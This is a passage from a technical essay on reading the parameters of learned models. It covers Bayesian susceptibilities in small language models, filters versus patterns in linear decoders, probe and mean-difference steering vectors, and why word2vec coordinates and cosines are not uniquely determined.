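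Susceptibilities were also almost uncorrelated with the effect of ablation on the same tokens. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure adds something new. It also makes a susceptibility a poor predictor of what would happen if the head were removed.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from asterisks used for formatting, while the variable names h, u and y shared a cluster when they followed a multiplication sign. About half the clusters (259) matched a feature that another method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in the activations of a larger Pythia model. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting that figure, partly because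 several features can be active on one token while each token belongs to only one cluster.

Sampling is the least reliable step. Baker and colleagues name it as their main limitation and say that the effect of its settings is poorly understood. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found that standard settings failed on Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. The samples moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so they no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the researchers held the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the resulting "posterior" reflected the prior and almost nothing from the data, which is an extreme form of the Beta(10, 10) problem.

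Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their samples to a region where predictions stay nearly the same, and used them to estimate how tightly each of the model's 144 components is constrained, which is a different quantity from a susceptibility. The components' ranking by this estimate agreed fairly well with their ranking by ablation on artificial strings of brackets, with a rank correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. These results are a good reason to check how far the samples moved before interpreting results from a larger model, though they don't show that the samples from the 3-million-weight model moved too far.

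### Whether probabilistic models are readable by nature

Gordon and colleagues' clusters have clear names, such as "months and seasons". A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the names, and people then reviewed them. The posterior supplied only the groups. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks something similar is true of probabilistic models in general, and that people overlook it.

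Wentworth's example in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* is a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference. The season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret only because of its labels, which the calculations don't use. The same structure could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. If random strings replaced the labels, the calculations would stay the same, but a reader couldn't tell what the diagram described. Wentworth argues that interpretability is about connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and that a node labelled "tree" needs as much checking as a neuron that seems to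 respond to trees.

A commenter on the same page accepts the point but objects to the title. Suppose a problem takes M unlabelled parameters with a probabilistic program and a much larger number, N, with deep learning. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice, and recommending the probabilistic program for its clarity would be misleading. The commenter suggests the defensible claim is that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

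Wentworth is right that Bayesian updating doesn't determine what a distribution is about. Without its labels, Beta(9, 33) could describe rivers or faulty light bulbs. But a reader who knows how the distribution was made can still tell from its two parameters that it describes the rate of something, that the rate is probably between 0.09 and 0.34, and that a flat prior contributed 2 of the 42 trials. A reader can learn much less from a single hidden weight in a Bayesian neural network, even with its full posterior, because the weight's mean may be an average over interchangeable units.

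## Reading the weights of a fitted linear model

A linear model has no hidden units to swap, so it doesn't have the problem that makes averages meaningless in a Bayesian neural network. But its weights can still be ambiguous when its features overlap. The simplest case is two features that always have the same value, like the words "invoice" and "attached" in the spam filter. Counting, gradient descent and Bayesian updating each handle this case differently.

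Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from two features. Each feature is +1 when it points to yes and −1 when it points to no. The two outcomes are equally common, and each feature is right 80% of the time. The features always have the same value, as they would if someone had exported one measurement twice under different names. The second copy adds no information, so the probability of yes when both are +1 is still 80%.

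### Three algorithms on the same data

Naive Bayes is a classifier that computes its weights from counts. It adds up each feature's weight of evidence as if the features were independent within each class. Each feature is +1 in 80% of the yes cases and 20% of the no cases, so its weight is ln 4, or 1.386. A value of −1 is equally strong evidence for no, so with this coding one weight covers both values. When both features are +1, the log-odds of yes are 2.773, a probability of 94%. This is too high because naive Bayes has counted the same evidence twice.

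Logistic regression trained by gradient descent correctly predicts 80%. The log-odds of 80% are 1.386, so the loss is lowest whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1.386, which is true of infinitely many pairs of weights. Because the features are identical, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. Training from (0, 0) ends at (0.693, 0.693), and training from (1, 0) ends at (1.193, 0.193).

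For the Bayesian version, let the two weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data depend only on the sum of the weights. The difference has a prior variance of 2 and keeps it however much data there is. Since w₁ is half of the sum plus half of the difference:

Var(w₁) = ¼ Var(w₁ + w₂) + ¼ × 2

If the features predict 80 of 100 examples correctly, the standard deviation is about 0.24 for the sum and 0.72 for each weight. With unlimited data, the sum is known exactly, but each weight still has a standard deviation of 0.71.

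| | w₁ | w₂ | P(yes) if both are +1 | P(yes) if only the first is +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 1.386 | 1.386 | 94% | 50% |
| Logistic regression from (0, 0) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 80% | 50% |
| Logistic regression from (1, 0) | 1.193 | 0.193 | 80% | 73% |
| Bayesian, unlimited data | 0.693 ± 0.71 | 0.693 ± 0.71 | 80% | 50% |

The last column describes a case that never occurs in the data, though it could occur later if one of the two exports broke. The two logistic regressions, which agree on every training example, disagree here only because they started from different weights.

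The naive Bayes weight of 1.386 measures how strongly the feature favours yes when it is the only evidence. Like a raw count, the weight doesn't depend on the other features, but the sum of the weights is unreliable.

A logistic regression weight is the feature's contribution to the log-odds while the other features stay fixed. If someone deletes the second copy and retrains the model, the first copy's weight becomes 1.386, whatever it was before. A small weight therefore doesn't show that a feature is a poor predictor. The feature with a weight of 0.193 in the table is right 80% of the time.

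The Bayesian result shows that the split between the two weights is arbitrary. Their sum is certain, and only how to divide it is uncertain. To see this, a reader needs the correlation between the weights (here −1) as well as their standard deviations. From the standard deviations alone, a reader could easily conclude that neither feature matters, because each weight is within one standard deviation of zero.

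All of these differences come from the overlap. If the two features were independent within each class, naive Bayes and logistic regression would both converge to a weight of 1.386 for each feature given enough data, and 94% would be correct.

### Generative and discriminative weights

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares generative and discriminative classifiers, whose standard examples are naive Bayes and logistic regression. A generative classifier models how inputs and labels occur together, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of a label, while a discriminative classifier directly models the probability of the label given the inputs. Naive Bayes and logistic regression can both end up as a weighted sum of the same features.

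Ng and Jordan prove that with unlimited data the discriminative classifier makes no more errors than its generative counterpart. The proof is about wrong answers, not overconfidence. In the example with two identical features, naive Bayes and logistic regression make the same errors, because 94% and 80% both lead to a prediction of yes. Suppose we add a third feature that is right 90% of the time and is independent of the other two within each class. Naive Bayes gives it a weight of ln 9, or 2.197, which is more than the weight of either copy but less than their combined 2.773. When the copies disagree with the third feature, naive Bayes therefore makes the prediction the copies favor, and it is right only 80% of the time overall. Logistic regression gives the copies a combined weight of 1.386, so its prediction always matches the third feature and is right 90% of the time overall.

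Naive Bayes needs less data than logistic regression. Each of its weights depends only on the counts for one feature, and the chance that those counts are badly off falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. Ng and Jordan show that for n features, a number of examples proportional to log n is enough to get all the weights nearly right, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to n. The predictions converge this quickly only under further conditions, roughly that most features carry some information about the label. In experiments on 15 datasets, they often found that naive Bayes did better with few examples and logistic regression did better with many. So on a small dataset, naive Bayes may predict better as well as having weights that are easier to read.

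### Filters and patterns

Discriminative weights are arbitrary when features are identical. Even unique and optimal weights can be misleading when features share noise, because some of the weights may only cancel that noise, as in the brain decoder described earlier.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal s, such as whether a person is performing a task, plus a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

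x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first gives exactly s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains no signal. Haufe and colleagues call a weight vector like this a filter, which specifies how to combine the channels to extract the signal. A pattern specifies how strongly the signal shows up in each channel, and here the pattern is (1, 0).

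It's possible to calculate the pattern from the filter. Let ŝ be the extracted signal, which is the weighted sum of the channels with weights w. Now describe the channels in terms of ŝ:

x = a ŝ + ε

Here a is the pattern, and ε is everything in the channels that is uncorrelated with ŝ. (All variables have a mean of zero.) Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Because ŝ is a weighted sum of the channels, Cov(x, ŝ) is also equal to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Therefore:

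a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

Each entry of the pattern is the slope of the regression line that predicts one channel from the extracted signal. As a numerical check, let s and d be independent with variances 1 and 9. The first channel then has variance 10, the second has variance 9, and their covariance is 9.

Σw = (10 × 1 + 9 × (−1), 9 × 1 + 9 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

The variance of ŝ is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be. However, the first channel's filter weight depends heavily on the second channel. Without the second channel, the best least-squares weight for the first would fall from 1 to 0.1, because nine tenths of the first channel's variance comes from the distractor.

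For the two identical features, the same correction gives a pattern that doesn't depend on where training started. Their variances and covariance are all 1, so the weights (0.693, 0.693) and (1.193, 0.193) both give the pattern (0.72, 0.72).

A channel without signal can even get the largest weight. Haufe and colleagues construct an example in which two classes differ by 3 units in the first channel and not at all in the second, while the noise in the two channels is correlated. Linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that is optimal for such data, uses the filter

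w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average measurements in the two classes. In the example, the filter is proportional to (1, 2). The extra weight is useful, since it raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92. Multiplying this filter by Σ cancels Σ⁻¹ and leaves μ₊ − μ₋, which is proportional to (1, 0). So for this classifier the pattern is just the difference between the class averages, and one can calculate it without training a classifier at all. The same holds for ordinary least-squares regression, whose pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the outcome. Other classifiers, including logistic regression, give this result only approximately.

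To test the correction on more complicated data, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels on a grid, in which the signal made up 10% of the measurements, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The weights of ordinary logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After the correction, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for all three versions. The uncorrected weights were also large in a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor, and stable enough to pass a significance test. Therefore, neither a significant weight nor one that stays nonzero under a penalty designed to set most weights to zero is evidence that its channel contains the signal.

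### What the correction can't do

A poor filter can produce a misleading pattern. For example, applying the filter (1, 0) to the two channels with the heartbeat extracts mostly heartbeat. The correction then gives the pattern (1, 0.9), which wrongly suggests that the second channel contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking how accurately the model predicts before interpreting its pattern. They also note that the correction can't separate two correlated brain processes.

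Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, question how often uncorrected weights mislead. They took recordings from electrodes in the brain of one epilepsy patient at rest, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels, and trained two kinds of classifier to detect it. Channels without the signal ranked too high only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and they rarely reached the top ten. For one classifier, a support vector machine, the average cosine between the weights and the true signal was 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 for whole channels. Testing each channel separately produced false positives when the signal was strong.

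This is good evidence that uncorrected weights aren't always nonsense, but it's hard to know how far it generalises. In linear discriminant analysis, a stronger signal doesn't help. If the difference between the classes in the (1, 2) example were ten times as large, both weights would be too, and the second would still be double the first. The improvement probably depends on the classifiers that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda used and on their data, which had about 38,000 features and only 116 trials. They say it isn't straightforward to tell whether a real dataset is one of the favourable cases.

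A correct pattern still doesn't show what causes what. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, distinguish two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers choose a stimulus at random and then measure the brain. If a channel varies with the stimulus, the stimulus must affect it, directly or indirectly. In the second, researchers measure the brain before recording a response, such as which hand the person moves. A channel that varies with the response may be one of its causes, or the two may share a hidden cause, and the pattern doesn't show which.

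Filters are ambiguous in both kinds of experiment. If a stimulus affects one brain area, which in turn affects another, the second area may get no weight because the first already contains all the information. An area that the stimulus doesn't affect may get a large weight because it helps cancel noise. Weichwald and colleagues think this second case provides useful information about the state of the brain. They also show that comparing both kinds of model can reveal more than either alone. For example, if a stimulus affects a channel but removing that channel doesn't make the stimulus harder to predict, the effect on that channel must be indirect.

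The two identical features violate an assumption behind this rule. Removing either copy loses no information because the other remains, so the rule would wrongly classify both as indirect effects. Weichwald and colleagues explicitly assume that the data contain no such coincidences. They also note that patterns from the covariance formula detect only linear relationships, so using them with these rules requires the further assumption that all the variables are jointly Gaussian.

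### Concept directions in language models

Researchers look for concepts in a language model's activations much as neuroscientists look for signals in brain recordings. To find a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, they collect texts about the bridge and texts about other things, and record the model's activations at one layer. They can then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two sets and use its weight vector as the direction. Or they can subtract the average activation for the other texts from the average for the bridge texts.

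Fitting a probe and taking the mean difference give different vectors from the same activations. The probe is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows for any concept that is either present or absent. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the filter shows where one can detect a concept, while the pattern shows where the concept is. The two vectors would point in the same direction for every concept only if the activations varied equally in all directions.

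In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two vectors on 500 concepts, using two layers from each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They tested detection, which means telling whether a text contains the concept, and steering, which means adding the vector to the activations to make the model write about the concept. They report detection as the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

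| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. It steered better in all four layers, with a larger gap in the earlier layer of each model. Both vectors scored far below a prompt asking the model to mention the concept. A vector that Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering did much better than both, but it was still far behind prompting on the larger model.

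The example with the filter (1, 2) suggests why a probe might steer badly. The class averages differ by (3, 0). Moving an input along the filter by (0.6, 1.2) changes the classifier's score as much as moving it by that full difference, but it moves the first channel only a fifth as far and moves the second by about three of its standard deviations. The classifier now assigns the input to the other class, although the input doesn't resemble that class. If something similar happens in a language model, adding a probe's weights may disturb the activations a lot while hardly changing the concept. This probably explains part of the gap in *AxBench*, but Wu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

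A weakness of the mean difference is that it contains everything that differs between the two sets of texts. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model under study wrote most of the texts without it. The mean difference may therefore include the difference between the two models' writing styles. This problem also affects probes, and it is the language-model equivalent of the correlated processes that Haufe's correction can't separate.

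The sparse autoencoder results show even more clearly that detection and steering are separate abilities. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features. Each feature has one vector for detecting it and another for writing it back into the activations. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature for each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

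Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results underrate sparse autoencoders. Citing Haufe and colleagues, they treat the detecting vector as a poor guide to what a feature represents and use the writing vector instead. They also labelled the features differently, by matching them to the tags people had put on their Stack Exchange posts. On the *AxBench* test, their features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and scored 0.615 in the original study, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only features that had already done well on a test meant to predict steering ability, so the result applies to a favourable subset.

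A vector can look better in a comparison simply because it was added at a greater strength, so *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares vectors at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. It also tests a range of directions from the filter to the mean difference. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes a vector optimised directly for the intervention. If even this vector fails, the problem is probably with adding any single vector, rather than with the method used to calculate it.

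### Which vector to use

The filter is the natural choice for prediction because it cancels noise. With few examples, naive Bayes may be more accurate, and in *AxBench* the mean difference was as good a detector as the probe. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can separate the classes better when the difference between their averages isn't the best way to tell them apart. The probe and the mean difference are easy to compare on data that neither was fitted to. A vector's accuracy is no reason to read its individual weights as a list of the important features.

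The pattern is the right vector for locating a signal, and for two classes it is usually the mean difference. A trained filter is still useful for checking whether the signal is strong enough to predict anything. If a channel has a large weight in the filter but almost none in the pattern, it probably helps cancel noise.

For an intervention on a language model, the mean difference is a better starting point than a probe, and a vector trained for steering may be better still. Someone who only wants the model to talk about a topic should try a prompt first. The pattern is also the right vector for checking whether a later calculation depends on a concept. In the example where the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, 2), a calculation with the weights (2, −1) depends on the class even though those weights are perpendicular to the filter, because its result changes by 2 for every unit of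 the first channel. A calculation is unaffected by the class only if its weights are perpendicular to the pattern, as (0, 1) is.

Neither a filter nor a pattern is enough to decide where to intervene. Haufe and colleagues mention a surgeon who has to decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. Using a filter, the surgeon could pick tissue that has nothing to do with the function. A pattern would at least identify tissue where the signal appears, but if the recordings came before the response, that tissue might only share a cause with the response. To find out, someone would have to change the activity there and see whether the response changes too.

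## Reading learned embeddings

Filters and patterns have one number per channel, so a reader at least knows which channel each number belongs to, but the positions in a learned word embedding have no labels. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives every word a vector of a few hundred numbers and sets them by gradient descent. The products of these vectors estimate a statistic that one could also get by counting, but no single number in a vector estimates such a statistic.

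### How word2vec arrives at a counting statistic

The best-known version of word2vec is skip-gram with negative sampling. It pairs each word in a corpus with the words a few positions to either side. Every word has two vectors: a word vector w for when it is the central word, and a context vector c for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair, the program also makes k false pairs by keeping the central word and drawing a neighbour at random, with common words drawn more often. Training then adjusts both sets of vectors to tell real pairs from false ones. The model's probability that a pair is real is

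P(real) = σ(w·c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

so the dot product w·c is the log-odds that the pair is real.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products are optimal. In the invented corpus of 1,000 pairs, "bank" and "river" occur together 8 times, against 0.8 times expected by chance. With k false pairs for each real one, the program will pair them falsely about 0.8k times. For this pair, training tries to maximise

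8 ln σ(w·c) + 0.8k ln σ(−w·c)

The maximum comes when the model's probability matches the actual share of real pairs, which is 8 out of 8 + 0.8k. The log-odds are then ln(8/0.8k), or ln 10 − ln k. The same steps work for any pair of words and give

w·c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

with the PMI in natural logarithms. For "bank" and "river", the dot product is 2.30 if k is 1 and 0.69 if k is 5. If k is 15, it is −0.41, although the words still occur together ten times as often as chance predicts. A negative product therefore doesn't show that two words avoid each other.

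The formula is Bayes' rule in log-odds form. Before the words in a pair are taken into account, the odds that the pair is real are 1 to k, so the prior log-odds are −ln k. The PMI is the weight of evidence that the two words add.

The result assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to take its own best value. It also assumes that the program draws false neighbours in proportion to their frequency. The original word2vec instead raises the frequencies to the power 0.75, so the PMI needs the same adjustment. If two words never occur together, their product has no best value, because the first term disappears and training can keep improving the objective by making the product more negative.

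Levy and Goldberg measured how far training falls short of its optimum, using English Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 5, the training objective was 39.3% from its optimum for 100-dimensional vectors and 7.1% for 1,000-dimensional vectors. A table filled directly with PMI − ln k, with negative values set to zero, was within 0.0001% of the optimum.

But vectors closer to the optimum weren't always more useful. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", the best word2vec vectors answered 62.7% correctly and the best table 46.6%. On a mixed set of analogies, the table was slightly ahead. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec benefits from how it distributes its errors. When there are too few dimensions to get every product right, training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more, so it fits rare pairs less accurately. Reading a product as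 a PMI is therefore less reliable for rare pairs, whose counts are also the least reliable.

Other measurements of the approximation are mixed. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015) reports that vectors with about 300 dimensions can reproduce the PMI table closely. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compares word2vec vectors with vectors calculated from PMI, for the 10,000 most common words in a small corpus, and finds correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.8. So the formula is a good guide to what the products estimate, but an individual product may differ from it considerably.

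The loss matters here at least as much as gradient descent. Levy and Goldberg show that a similar method, noise-contrastive estimation, makes the product approach ln P(w | c) − ln k instead. For "bank" as the word and "river" as the context, the first term is ln 0.4, or −0.92, compared with 2.30 for word2vec. Both methods train on the same pairs by gradient descent, so you can't tell a PMI from a conditional probability just by knowing that gradient descent produced the vectors.

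### How the coordinates lose their names

The loss depends only on the dot products of word vectors and context vectors, and many different sets of vectors give the same dot products. Suppose there are two words and two contexts, each with a vector of two coordinates. Multiplying the first coordinate of every word vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every context vector by 3 leaves every dot product unchanged.

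| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Word 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Context 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Context 2 | (3, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Word 1 · context 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Word 1 · context 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 2 · context 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 2 · context 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine of the two words | 0 | 0.8 |

Every product stays the same, so the model's predictions and loss do too. But the two words look unrelated by the first cosine and very similar by the second. If we instead divided the word vectors' first coordinate by 3 and multiplied the context vectors' first coordinate by 3, the cosine would be −0.8.

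Rotating all the vectors by the same angle keeps their dot products and cosines the same but changes their individual coordinates. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 1) into (0, 1.41) or (1.41, 0), depending on the direction. More generally, *What the Vec?* points out that in a squared-error version of word2vec, one can multiply the word vectors by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the context vectors. So a coordinate of a learned embedding has no label, unlike a column in a table of counts.

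Coordinates from two models can't be compared directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), different text encoders' vectors for the same text had a cosine similarity of about 0. A learned translation raised it to between 0.80 and 0.87.

### When a cosine is determined

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show that the answer can depend on regularization, a penalty in the training loss that keeps the weights small. They study recommender systems in which the dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether the user will choose the item. These models have the same form as word2vec, with users and items in place of words and contexts.

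Let X be the table of which items each user chose. Each item has two vectors, a row of matrix A and a row of matrix B. A user's vector is the sum of the A rows for the items that the user chose, so XA holds all the user vectors, while the rows of B serve as the item vectors. The model's predictions are XABᵀ. The first option penalises the product of A and B, and the second penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately:

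λ‖ABᵀ‖²  or  λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries. The first penalty doesn't change when we stretch one set of vectors and shrink the other to match, so the cosines remain arbitrary. Steck and colleagues choose one permitted rescaling that makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Another rescaling gives the same cosines between users as the raw data, so those cosines reflect nothing the model learned about which users are alike.

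The second penalty does change, so it determines the cosines and leaves only rotation free. In the example above, a very weak penalty of this kind gives the two words the vectors (1.73, 1) and (1.73, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5. With squared-error loss, the cosine is 0.67 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 2, where the penalty removes the only direction in which the two words differ. The data are the same in all three cases, so a unique cosine isn't necessarily the right one. Steck and colleagues also leave open whether the unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

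In earlier experiments that the paper cites, the first penalty gave more accurate predictions on new data. A designer who chooses the more accurate model may therefore be choosing the one with arbitrary cosines.

Gradient descent can also determine the scale of each coordinate without a penalty. With very small steps, the sum of squares along each coordinate changes by the same amount in the word vectors as in the context vectors. If both sets start close to zero, they end up balanced, and the cosine in the example is again 0.5. If one set starts out much larger, some of the imbalance remains and the cosine is different. The result depends on the starting point because the loss does not determine the scale, as with the two identical features in logistic regression.

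*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the missing normalization. A stretch would generally change the vectors' lengths, so it isn't allowed if every vector must have length 1. This is a good argument for imposing the constraint during training. Bouhsine also allows normalization after training if the training objective is suitable. That condition is essential because normalizing alone doesn't change the cosine. For example, the cosine of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 0.8 both before and after dividing them by their lengths.

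Steck and colleagues suggest training on cosines too, or comparing users by their predicted choices instead of their vectors. The rescaling doesn't affect those predictions. The researchers' proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep models to have similar or worse problems. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether the cosine is reliable for a given text encoder.

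### What the vectors still say about words

The product of a word vector and a context vector measures how strongly the word is associated with a particular neighbouring word. Calculating it requires both sets of vectors, but people often save only the word vectors.

An even better quantity is the difference between two such products. If w₁ and w₂ are the vectors of two words, then at the optimum

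(w₁ − w₂)·c = ln [P(c | w₁) / P(c | w₂)]

The ln k cancels, and so does the overall frequency of the context. If "river" makes up 20% of the neighbours of "bank" and 5% of the neighbours of "office", the difference is ln 4, or 1.39. Unlike a PMI, this number doesn't depend on how much unrelated text the corpus contains. It is the weight of evidence that a neighbouring "river" provides for "bank" against "office".

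*What the Vec?* explains meaning in terms of these ratios. Two words are similar if they have nearly the same probabilities for all neighbours, so that all the ratios are close to 1. Two words are related if they occur together more often than they would by chance, which the product of a word vector and a context vector measures. In earlier work that the paper cites, comparing the word vector for "house" with other word vectors finds the similar words "mansion", "farmhouse" and "cottage", while comparing it with context vectors finds the related words "barn", "estate" and "kitchen".

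Giving each word the same vector in both roles would avoid the choice, but the paper shows that real vectors would then fit the PMI table less well. A word's product with itself would be a sum of squares, which can't be negative, while the PMI of a word with itself often should be. For example, "the" rarely occurs right next to another "the".

The same account explains analogies such as "man" is to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". The difference between the vectors for "king" and "man" is close to the difference between those for "queen" and "woman", so replacing "man" with "king" changes the probability of each neighbour by about the same factor as replacing "woman" with "queen". If two differences match exactly, they still match after any rotation or stretch, because every vector goes through the same transformation. But the usual method for finding the fourth word picks the word with the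 highest cosine, so a stretch can change its answer.

To test the account, the paper replaces the word2vec loss with the squared difference between each product and the PMI. Accuracy on analogies rose from 28.3% to 42.5%, and scores for similarity and relatedness also improved. The version that is easier to interpret also performed better in this comparison, which used only one small corpus.

In *The Differential Meaning of Models*, Stine and Deitrick (2025) define meaning more generally. The meaning of a set of items in a model is all the relations between pairs of those items, whatever coordinates the model uses. These relations depend on the data, the model and the measure of relatedness, so anyone who reports them has to name all three. Stine and Deitrick compare applying a measure to developing film, since one exposure can produce different pictures. We can therefore interpret a cosine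 of 0.8 between the two words above only if we also know how training fixed the scale.

Their definition also gives a way to check modelling decisions. They call a decision "meaningless" if it doesn't change the relations, and decisions like the choice of random seed should be meaningless in this sense. They trained topic models on 24,378 album reviews, with nine different numbers of topics and ten random seeds for each, then compared how the models related 1,000 of the reviews to one another. The topics might look different in every run, but that doesn't matter if the relations between reviews stay the same.

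A reader who wants named coordinates can choose them after the embeddings are learned. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) use independent component analysis to find axes that are as statistically independent as possible. Most words have values near zero on these axes, which makes each axis easier to name, and the cosine of two words becomes a sum with one term per axis. The method normally starts by rescaling the vectors so that they have the same spread in every direction, which removes any arbitrary stretch. The names apply only to the transformed vectors, whose axes the analyst chose using a stated criterion.

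### Which features come first

A vector with 300 dimensions can't hold everything in a PMI table with 189,533 columns. What it holds depends on the order in which the model learns things during training, and theorists can now predict that order for simple models.

The forerunner is a 2019 analysis by Saxe and colleagues of linear networks with two layers, which just multiply two matrices. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), they found exact formulas for the whole course of training, given squared error, inputs that don't overlap and small enough starting weights. Training then splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s that comes from the data. If u is how much of a pattern the network has learned so far, then

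du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, then fast, and it stops when u reaches s. If two patterns with strengths 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, the stronger one is half learned at time 1.04 and the weaker one at time 3.45. At time 1.04, the network has learned less than 1% of the weaker pattern, so the patterns appear almost one at a time.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found much the same for word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler approximation that gives very similar results in practice, then worked out exactly how the vectors change during training. The vectors acquire one new direction after another until they run out of dimensions. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, Karkada, Simon and colleagues could interpret each of the first directions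 as a broad topic.

The patterns are eigenvectors of a table calculated from the corpus. Each eigenvector has one number per word, and its eigenvalue gives its strength. In a follow-up, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give the entries of the table. If two words occur together y times as often as chance predicts, the entry is

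2(y − 1) / (y + 1)

For y = 2 this is 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For "bank" and "river", where y is 10, it is 1.64, while the PMI is 2.30. Two words that never occur together get −2 rather than minus infinity.

Under this theory, some directions have a meaning that single coordinates lack. If the vectors have the balanced scale that small starting weights produce, principal component analysis recovers the eigenvectors in order of strength, regardless of the rotation that training ended with. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes an idealised language in which each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes. In this language, the main eigenvectors of the PMI table approximately correspond to the attributes.

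However, this method can't separate two patterns of equal strength. For example, Karkada and colleagues show that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and they prove that under this condition the vectors lie on a closed loop. The strongest patterns are a sine wave and a cosine wave over the year, with equal eigenvalues. One pair of axes might contrast January with July and April with October, but a pair shifted by a month fits equally well. The text therefore determines the plane that contains the loop but not the axes within it.

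The loop remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. Many other words vary with the season, and how often they occur with each month is enough to put the months in order. A number in the vector for "April" may therefore depend more on words about weather or holidays than on the other months. The researchers also found similar loops inside large language models, although their proof covers only word embeddings.

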